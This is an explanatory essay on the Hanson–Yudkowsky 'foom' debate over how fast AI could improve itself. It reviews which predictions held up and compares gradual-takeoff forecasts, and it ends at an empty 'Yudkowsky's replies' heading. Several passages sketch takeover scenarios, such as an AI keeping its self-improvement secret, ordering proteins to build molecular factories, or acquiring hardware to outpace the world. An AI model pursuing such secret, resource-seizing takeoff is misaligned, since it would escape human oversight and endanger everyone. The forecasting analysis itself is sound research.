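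The genome limits the size of the instructions for growing a brain, but an adult brain also contains decades of learning. A short design can also be very hard to find, a point Yudkowsky overlooked in his 1999 nanotechnology forecast. By 2008 he was more careful, and told Hanson that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

His last argument was about speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the day ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that for an AI thinking a million times faster than a person, all the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours. The correct figure is about 21 hours, but the error doesn't affect his point. Hanson made the stronger objection that every rival team would have fast computers too, so speed alone could not explain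 why one team in a basement would beat all the others.

### Many small improvements, widely shared

Hanson began the main part of the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company had found tools that helped improve one another, and it planned to keep the improvements secret until it could suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

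The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

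Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", and said Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. If a programmer spends 5% of the day searching through code, even a perfect search tool saves only that 5%, and the programmer's brain stays the same. This explains why Engelbart's team did not achieve runaway improvement, but it also shows that an AI would have to speed up much of its own work before each improvement did much to speed up the next.

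Hanson's central distinction was between a mind's architecture, or basic design, and its content, the many particular things it knows and can do. He thought content mattered far more. New York is powerful because many people do many specific things there, and a better-planned city in an empty desert would attract few of them. Similarly, a well-designed mind that knew almost nothing would be far behind a civilisation that had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. Yudkowsky replied that such a mind could read much of that knowledge on the internet, and that intelligence was less like a city than like a car, a single machine with a function.

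Hanson agreed that architecture could make some difference. But he thought that even if a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness, the total gain of about a millionfold would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had mostly seen people rearrange a few old architectural ideas under new names.

He attributed human dominance to culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated. Culture may need a certain amount of support before it brings much benefit, which would create a threshold without any large change in the brain. He thought chimpanzees were useless as employees mainly because, like most animals, they will not take orders, but that does little to explain why none of them does science. Still, the fact that humans crossed one threshold is weak evidence that an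 AI would quickly cross several more.

Hanson compared the arrival of AI with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, the three events he thought had greatly increased the growth of human capacity. The first humans displaced their relatives almost completely. When farming spread, about half the gains went to the original farmers and their descendants, and half to neighbours who copied them or married into their families. The first industrial regions gained a smaller share still, because they needed suppliers and customers elsewhere and others could copy their methods. Hanson expected no single AI project to get far ahead, because innovations had come to spread to others more easily. He admitted that a sample of three events was a "weak" guide.

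Yudkowsky answered that AI projects of the time, unlike countries trading with one another, wrote most of their own code and could use little of what other projects had learned. Hanson expected this to change once AI became an industry. He compared it to the car industry, where later manufacturers had to fit in with fuel suppliers, repair shops and roads, though the first car's inventor did not. He thought shared standards would let a community of AI developers improve faster than any developer working alone.

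Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to reason about something that has never happened, and each made a fair criticism of the other. Hanson trusted ideas that economists had tested on many cases of growth. He distrusted Yudkowsky's "optimization power", the ability to hit small targets among a vast number of possibilities, because no research community had tested it. Yudkowsky objected that economists had only studied economies run by human brains. He said their models treated workers as "black boxes" and could not describe what happens when someone makes the mind inside larger or faster.

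Hanson also expected rapid growth. He guessed that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in a week to a month, instead of about sixteen years. At one doubling a month, the economy would be 4,096 times larger after a year. He thought many people and firms would share in this growth.

He also described one way he could be wrong. He expected the first humanlike machines to be emulations, computer models of scanned human brains. An emulation does not work at all until the last problem is solved, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap by then, the team that solved the problem could make a large number of copies at once. He thought this order of events relatively unlikely.

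The Jane Street audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided. Hanson gave himself little credit for the result, because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

### Twenty orders of magnitude

In a post of 10 December 2008, Hanson guessed that the takeover scenario required "over twenty orders of magnitude growth" in roughly a week. People often misattribute this figure to Yudkowsky, as a claim that an AI would become 10²⁰ times more capable in a week.

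Hanson measured capability by something like economic output. The world's population is about ten orders of magnitude larger than one person, so an AI able to beat the world would need roughly ten billion times a person's capacity. He also assumed that the AI would start far below one person. Since he put the total growth at twenty orders of magnitude, it would have to start at about a ten-billionth of a person's capacity, which seems very low for a program that can already redesign itself. To grow that much in a week, it would have to double about every two and a half hours.

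Yudkowsky replied that such growth in a week didn't sound right to him, except perhaps at "the tail end", once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that some number of years of work would bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and further after that. He did not say how long the stage between the critical point and nanotechnology would last.

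The next day Yudkowsky wrote that the core of his argument did not require a foom to take only a week, and that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight". He still thought that a foom, if one happened at all, would probably be fast by human standards. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult, but hardly unheard of.

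Yudkowsky's prediction, as he wrote it, is compatible with years of gradual progress before the critical point and with a two-year takeoff after it. Here too, the "weekend" was someone else's wording, an example Hanson used when he paraphrased Yudkowsky's view in 2013, four years before Tegmark's story.

### Three kinds of return

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast the dispute as an economic question about how much more thinking an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in becoming a better thinker. Yudkowsky described three possible answers as illustrations and warned that each relied on many other assumptions.

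In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, because the easy discoveries run out. An AI that puts a million units of work into improving itself gets back about 13.8 units. Adding those to the original million raises the return only from 13.81551 to 13.81552. People could build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve little more than one, and hiring humans would be cheaper.

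In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. AIs do a small but growing share of the world's mental work, so growth speeds up without a sudden break. No single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The first AI to reach this point rewrites its software or takes over much more hardware, and becomes clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories.

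Laboratory work limits the speed of the process. Yudkowsky knew of some labs with a 72-hour turnaround, so ten rounds of testing would take a month. A timescale of hours is therefore plausible only for the part of the process that happens inside computers, unless the AI gets its designs right almost immediately.

A member of the Jane Street audience had made a similar objection, that a factory takes a long time to build however fast its designer thinks. Yudkowsky answered with a story about two aliens watching the first humans. One says that intelligence will never achieve much, because the brain has no control over the ribosomes that build living things. People got around this by building factories, far faster than evolution had produced ribosomes. He thought an AI could bypass our factories in the same way. The story makes a new kind of industry easier to imagine, but it gives no reason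 to expect one within days.

The report did not claim to settle the question. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a formula and say which formulas the historical evidence ruled out. He also wrote that people probably could not know when an intelligence explosion would happen.

### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the question its most widely used form:

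Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, the system improves twice as fast.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises how Bostrom used the equation. He expected effort to rise once an AI reached the human level, because success would attract money and attention. After a later point, which he called the crossover, the AI itself would supply most of the effort, so each gain would increase the effort behind the next. Difficulty might fall at the same time if a single missing insight made everything else work, if the AI quickly read the whole internet, or if its owners bought more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff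 was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

| Bostrom's class | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

These classes leave a gap where Yudkowsky's "weeks" would be, and they would count his two-year foom as moderate.

The guide found the case for speed weak. It argued that a system would probably need to have read most of the internet and be using a great deal of hardware to reach the human level, so those gains would no longer be available for a sudden jump. It also pointed out that investment in many technologies rises without any project coming to rival the rest of the world. Funding for renewable energy, for example, climbed steeply around 1980, but the usual measures of progress hardly changed.

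The guide uses Google to show how far away the crossover might be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time. Their next improvement then comes only 1.0005 times faster. To approach the crossover, Google would have to provide most of what its employees need to do their work.

### How much depends on one exponent

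The following illustration is the author's own. Let I be the intelligence of an AI, with I = 1 at the start, and measure time in years. Suppose that it improves according to

dI/dt = Iᵃ

After the crossover, the effort behind further improvement is roughly proportional to I, so the exponent a depends on how the difficulty changes as I rises. Dividing effort by difficulty gives a = 0.5 if difficulty rises with the square root of I, a = 1 if it stays constant, and a = 2 if it is inversely proportional to I.

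| Exponent | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| a = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| a = 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1,024 | Diverges |
| a = 2 | 2 | Diverges | – | – |

"Diverges" means that the formula gives an infinite value at that moment. A real machine would run out of hardware, energy or things to discover before then, so in practice the formula describes something that eventually grows explosively until one of these limits stops it.

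When a = 2, the growth looks unremarkable at first. The AI takes six months to double its intelligence, and reaches 1,000 times its starting level less than nine hours before the end of the year. In those last hours, the formula takes its intelligence to infinity. Yudkowsky described the same pattern in his reply to Hanson, a long build-up followed by a very fast end.

Much of the debate can be read as an argument about the value of a. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, each harder to find than the last, which would keep a at or below 1. The steady exponential growth of economies corresponds to a = 1. Yudkowsky read human evolution as showing that brains kept improving without the work becoming much harder, which is a reason to expect a to be at least 1. Faster thinking or a series of deep insights could push it higher. Early measurements would do little to settle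 the question, because after a year the results for a = 1 and a = 1.1 differ by only about 5%. By the tenth year, the formula with a = 1 gives 22,026, while the one with a = 1.1 has gone to infinity.

The speed of growth depends on a constant factor as well as the exponent. Multiplying the right-hand side by 0.01 would make every process in the table a hundred times slower, so with a = 2 the explosion would come after a century. A process with a = 1 can still be extremely fast if its doubling time is short, as it is in a nuclear bomb. The variable I could also stand for the intelligence of one program in a basement, as Yudkowsky expected, or of thousands of companies that learn from one another. In the second case, growth could be explosive and Hanson could still be right that no single project would leave the others behind.

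## How the claims made in the foom debate have held up

Nobody can yet judge the central claim of the foom debate, because no AI has taken over its own redesign in the way Yudkowsky described. But he and Hanson also made many smaller claims about how AI would develop, and events have tested several of them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he had done better than Hanson. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn went back to the text of the debate and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better.

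### How the review worked

To avoid cherry-picking, 1a3orn judged a single document, the 700-page book of the debate, and gave page numbers. The review covers only claims about which strong evidence was available by 2023.

To assess the list of Kurzweil's predictions reprinted in Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Disappointment in the Future*, Hanson asked in a comment for a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. The foom debate includes rival forecasts but hardly any probabilities, so nobody can compute Brier scores. 1a3orn instead asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by events.

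By that test Hanson "probably does a little better", though 1a3orn could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn had skimmed parts of the book and thought the most likely mistake was having missed a statement. The review omits two important statements, one that counts against Hanson and one that counts against Yudkowsky.

The total also depends on how the reviewer divides up the claims. Hanson's wins on exchanging learned content and on spreading improvements both follow from his prediction that AI designs would converge, so they are closer to one success than two. A later reader objected more harshly, comparing the debate to astrology. This reader suggested that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has come, perhaps the prediction was never definite.

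Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, judged the debate's claims separately in a comment. He would have waited to judge most of them, since neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson thought the decisive period had begun. But he thought events had already clearly favoured Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson on compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

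The last column of this table brings the verdicts up to date.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 2023 review | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coded knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, almost certain |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, almost certain |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson | Hanson in practice, though Yudkowsky had a point |
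| Do improvements spread between projects? | Very little | Yes | Hanson | Hanson, for improvements that people make |
| Which matters more, algorithms or compute? | Algorithms | Compute and knowledge | Hanson | Hanson, fairly sure |
| Does AI need human-made knowledge? | Not much | A great deal | Unclear | Hanson so far |
| Can one simple design do many things? | Yes, he later said | No | No clear prediction | Leans to Yudkowsky |
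| How many insights does AI need? | About ten | Thousands, mostly small | Leans to Hanson | Unsettled |

### Cyc and brain emulation

In Lenat's Cyc project, people enter common-sense facts by hand. For example, "Bob is an engineer" becomes a link between "Bob" and "engineer" labelled "works as". A program then draws conclusions from long chains of such links. By 2023 the company behind Cyc claimed that it contained 25 million of these facts.

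In December 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected serious AI projects to import what it contained if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's contents fake knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. He said Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would be left with counting and a little logic. Hanson replied that this was a terrible test of knowledge, because replacing every word a person speaks or hears would also destroy their ability to converse.

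Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The leading AI systems don't need its contents, and Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have too little knowledge or the wrong kind. But the symbol test was a poor way to show this. A language model receives words as numbers, so it would learn just as well if every English word were swapped for an arbitrary symbol before training. Unlike Cyc, it learns the relations between the symbols from an enormous amount of text. Hanson backed the wrong way of getting knowledge into a machine, but his underlying belief that machines knew too little has held up better.

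Hanson thought brain emulation was slightly more likely to come before AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men had been very unsure about dates. The gap between AI and emulation has since widened. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not a working copy. This also makes it less likely that emulation will cause the sudden jump Hanson had allowed for.

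### Exchanging knowledge and copying improvements

Yudkowsky gave a technical reason for expecting one AI to get far ahead of the rest. He wrote that if two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Sharing what they had learned would be hard even if they ran the same code, and much harder if they had different designs. He thought it was easier to let each new program learn everything for itself.

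Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then settles on a few, so sharing would become easy once AI was an industry with common standards.

The designs have converged. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, and most use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner, noting that developers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and adapt it to another. They can also combine two versions of the same image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

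Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that averaging works only if the two networks share a starting point and the early part of their training, and most large language models don't share these. Christiano judged this item in Yudkowsky's favor, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch and throw away a surprising amount of earlier work. Another reader answered that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text generated by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

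These readers were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky's apple example concerns two separately trained minds that try to merge their concepts directly, which is still difficult. But he concluded that an AI would have to do nearly all its own learning, and this is wrong because there are easier ways to share. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, and anyone can download and build on them. A developer can also train one model on another's answers. Rivals do this with each other's models, sometimes without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models this way.

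Yudkowsky made the same argument about improvements to an AI's program, which he expected to stay in the project that made them. By 2011 he accepted that chess programmers had gained from one another's techniques, but he kept his general view. 1a3orn judged Hanson "entirely correct", since a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. One reader objected that Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that improves its own code, while 1a3orn's examples are improvements that people make and publish. The objection is fair, and the claim about self-improving AI remains untested. But Yudkowsky based that claim on the variety of AI designs in 2008, and most of that variety has since disappeared.

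Secrecy could still keep improvements in one place. In the debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and that he knew of no group of firms that shared discoveries only with each other. Hanson answered that a software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that its secrets will leak as employees come and go, because it gains from other companies' leaks.

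The leading AI companies have become more secretive since then. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's design and the amount of compute used to train it. But ideas still spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. It did not publish the method, but four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, with its weights and a description of the training.

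### Compute against algorithms

Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". It mattered to his argument because a team in a basement could take over the world only if it didn't need a vast amount of hardware. Hanson said in 2011 that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for people to apply old methods "more vigorously", and that new designs contributed only a little.

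1a3orn thought this was perhaps the central trend of the following decade, and that Yudkowsky had got it wrong. The usual starting point for modern AI is AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, almost 11 percentage points below the runner-up's. Its main techniques already existed, but its designers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have.

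A passage that 1a3orn did not quote makes Yudkowsky's position look worse. In a post of 7 December 2008, he listed ways in which people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He granted that two other methods on the list, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he did not say the same of this one. He also recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks and replying, "I think emphatically not." Companies have since raised far more than venture capital to do almost exactly what he described.

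Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. The largest known data centre, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the industry standard in 2023.

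One reader of the 2023 review defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 could have built a small language model within a year, on the hardware they had, if they had been given a description of the transformer. In this reader's view, modern chips would have helped them less, because they would still have needed many years to work out what to do with them.

A rough calculation supports the second half of this. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. GPT-J, a modest language model from 2021, took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations to train, so Roadrunner could have trained it in about six months at full speed. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would have taken Roadrunner about 16,000 years. In 2008, then, training a weak language model would have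 required only a new algorithm, but training anything like today's systems would also have required far more compute.

The same reader doubted that money mattered much, since in 2023 almost any technology company with the right experts could afford to build a leading model. That argument has held up poorly. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year.

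Some evidence still supports Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. So a change in method more than doubled the rate of progress, although the method uses a lot of compute. Running a model also takes much less compute than training it, and by 2023 people could run small language models on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that these models were far less capable than the largest ones and could not keep learning on a laptop.

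Yudkowsky later attributed the use of so much compute to researchers' limitations rather than to any requirement of computer science. He may be right that a human-level mind could, in principle, fit on a 2008 desktop, though this has never been tested. But anyone who had relied on that claim to predict the next eighteen years would have been badly misled.

### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The earlier AlphaGo was trained on games between human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and was stronger than any person after three days of playing against itself. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

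Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program's success favoured his side. Hanson had said that a well-designed mind would be of little use without the knowledge that civilisation had accumulated. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a better player. Yudkowsky had said in the debate, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought Go had borne this out.

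Yudkowsky also argued that a single laboratory had built the program, whereas Hanson expected AI to need parts from many specialised companies. He added that programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far above human level in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against it, and concluded that reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position.

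Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system with fixed rules, where a program can practise without limit. He wrote that people still took centuries to learn to play it well. He argued that if Hanson's side now believed the real world contained vital knowledge no AI could pick up quickly, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because the world would end if it was false.

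Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to learn fast. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He expected AI as broad as the whole economy to need very complicated combinations of such tools, so he thought having one more tool was little evidence about whether the last one needed would let its inventors overtake everyone else.

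Some of Hanson's readers thought he gave AlphaGo Zero's result too little weight. The program lacked some of the complicated parts of earlier versions and played better, which is the opposite of what his argument would suggest. One reader who found Hanson's view more convincing said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would change their mind.

The exchange left out how much compute the learning took. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs" (Google's chips for neural networks), but that is the hardware it needed to play. To learn, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves a game, that would take about 1,500 four-TPU machines running at once. The program made up for its lack of human knowledge with hardware that few organisations could afford, so the result supports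 Yudkowsky about knowledge and Hanson about compute.

Yudkowsky may also have overestimated how much AlphaGo's rise surprised people. He later recalled that skilled forecasters had given the program a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader found that two public forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65% shortly before the match.

### Learning from human text

The most capable general systems developed differently from AlphaGo Zero. 1a3orn pointed out that companies train language models on a large share of all human writing and choose the mixture carefully. Google's 2023 paper on PaLM 2 listed 18 people for work on the data, more than for the model's design. Christiano also judged Hanson right on this point, but 1a3orn hesitated because it wasn't clear which kind of system would matter more in the end.

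1a3orn also said that two programs that play complex video games could not learn without human examples to start from. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft II player, but OpenAI's Dota 2 player learned by playing against itself, with rewards its programmers designed by hand and some choices they scripted.

Since 2024 AI companies have relied less on human text alone. They first train a model to predict text, then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This second stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-teaching. Companies rarely publish how much compute it takes, so its share across the industry is unknown. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, xAI showed the two stages using roughly equal amounts of compute.

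Hanson's view has still held up better than Yudkowsky's, because the second stage of training starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of human writing. In a December 2008 comment, Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI project would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which describes the training of a language model well. The case for Yudkowsky's view would be much stronger if somebody built an equally general system without first training it on human writing.

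### GPT-3 and a prediction nobody can find

Yudkowsky also counts GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a success for his side. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected developers to train separate systems for separate subjects. Yudkowsky recalled answering that people have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, and design cars anyway. He said reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", since GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had argued for.

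1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. In the closest passage, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to do biological research as well as a person could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy able to make toasters can also make other things. This predicts that the system would be general, but not that it would be simple, and 1a3orn concluded that Yudkowsky had probably never made the claim he remembered.

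His memory of Hanson's position is more accurate. On 6 December 2008, in a passage that the review does not quote, Hanson wrote that the idea of creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Language model developers do something close to this with raw text. One critic of the review said that Hanson, as far as they remembered his views, should have expected modern AI not to work at all.

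GPT-3 would have surprised its first users more if they had believed Hanson than if they had believed Yudkowsky. The evidence for generality has become stronger since the review, because a single model in 2026 can write software, translate and describe a photograph. Hanson could reply that the training text is full of human knowledge, and that nobody has yet reached human level across the whole economy. Still, Yudkowsky deserves credit for expecting general systems, but not for predicting how people would build them.

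### How many insights it took

Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten more big insights is hard to check, because people disagree about what counts as one. Hanson had expected thousands of insights, most of them small. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson's view, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through many little changes.

One reader thought the main difference between the two was more compute, with a lot of engineering to make it work, and offered a bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code and at most two new ideas. That time has passed. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 performed about as well as GPT-4 and probably used less compute, but the company's report describes many refinements. The outcome is hard to judge because a supporter of Yudkowsky can call these refinements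 minor engineering, and a supporter of Hanson can reply that minor engineering was what made the difference.

A short list of the largest steps since 2008 might include training deep networks on graphics chips, the transformer, pre-training on huge amounts of text, and training reasoning models. That fits Yudkowsky's estimate comfortably, but he expected big insights to let one team get far ahead of everyone else, and none of these did.

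In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that he might change his mind if he saw big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Reasoning models are a plausible example. But rivals copied them within months, so they are better evidence that AI progress can come in jumps than that one project can keep the gains to itself.

### Whether anyone has pulled away

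Foom requires one company to outpace the rest of the world combined, and none has. As of December 2026, several firms sell models of similar ability, and the best models with published weights are months behind them. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release, so a company might have a larger lead with models it has kept private.

The distribution of hardware also makes a runaway lead look difficult for now. Epoch AI reports that most of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories. SpaceXAI has the largest known data centre, but Meta expects to have one that is more than twice as powerful by January 2028. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. A team working in a basement would have to rent or steal such hardware.

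Hanson's view that gains would be spread widely across the industry is becoming less accurate in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may control a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. They would then compete with one another and with far fewer outsiders.

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky described a path to AI that he thought unlikely and that he wrote would count against him "to some degree" if it happened. In it, programmers who only partly understood intelligence built a mind that did many things well but could not redesign itself. Because it would already be using huge amounts of hardware, adding more would not set off an intelligence explosion, and its makers would push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. This closely describes AI development from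 2012 to at least 2023.

In the same post he also wrote that programmers could not keep smoothly improving such a mind past the level of a very clever person, to something mildly superhuman, without it coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. If AI surpasses very clever people across the board and progress stays smooth, he will have been wrong about the main question as well.

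## The rival forecast of gradual takeoff, and the bets between the two sides, 2018 to 2026

Hanson had expected brain emulation to come first, and his case for gradual takeoff looked dated as machine learning advanced. Christiano restated the case for machine learning in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, but he was less sure of it than Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

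Christiano thought the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen in the years before superintelligence. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that affects the world almost as much. He therefore expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the most capable AI arrived. As a testable version of this claim, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

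Whether takeoff is gradual matters for safety work. If Christiano is right, people will see the change coming and can test weaker systems before they have to trust stronger ones. If he is wrong, they may have to prepare everything in advance, while most of the world still believes powerful AI is decades away.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

The world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. It now grows by less than 3%, which doubles it roughly every 25 years. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long each doubling since the year 0 had taken. The first took 1,000 years, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15. His "slow" takeoff would be almost four times as fast as the fastest growth on record, and only the first stage.

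If output doubled in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, it would be 16 times larger after 15 years. At the present rate, the same growth would take a century.

The word "slow" has caused much confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people mix up how smooth the change is with how soon it comes, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In Tom Davidson's model of a gradual takeoff, described in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. On Bostrom's scale, that would be a moderate takeoff.

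Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later. Both claims can be true, because on the gradual view AI matters longer before superintelligence arrives, but not necessarily at an earlier date.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

Christiano based his case largely on history. Most inventions have crude predecessors that are already somewhat useful, and he regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts, a research group, tried to find out how common such exceptions are. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace explained that the group breaks a large question into smaller ones until it reaches something it can answer. For example, it asked whether fairly good cotton gins, machines that separate cotton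 fibre from its seeds, existed just before Eli Whitney's famous one, since that would make his an improvement rather than a leap.

The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention raised it by 100 units at once, the jump counted as 100 years. The group found ten events that clearly produced jumps of a century or more, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and a new kind of superconductor in 1987.

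Large jumps do happen, but a random sample of technologies would probably have contained fewer than ten, because the researchers looked for technologies in which people suspected a jump. A jump in a measurement can also have little immediate effect. The 1858 cable cut the time for a message to cross the Atlantic from days to hours, but it failed within weeks, and the next working one came eight years later. This fits Christiano's view that new inventions usually start small and become important only as an industry improves them.

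In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to measure how many years of earlier progress AlphaGo represented. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's figures, its best system was about 3,200 points above a program from 2012, which amounted to 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano estimated that AlphaGo was about ten years ahead of the trend. That is a big jump, but AI Impacts set its threshold for a large one at 100 years. Yudkowsky suspected that with enough hindsight, somebody can always find a measure that makes progress look smooth.

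For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied Christiano's criterion to the past, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had doubled over a period four times as long. One possible case dates from about 9000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before, but this isn't strictly an exception because output had doubled during the 1,200 years that ended in 1200 and then declined. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that a sudden takeoff would break a pattern that has held for most of history.

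### Yudkowsky's replies

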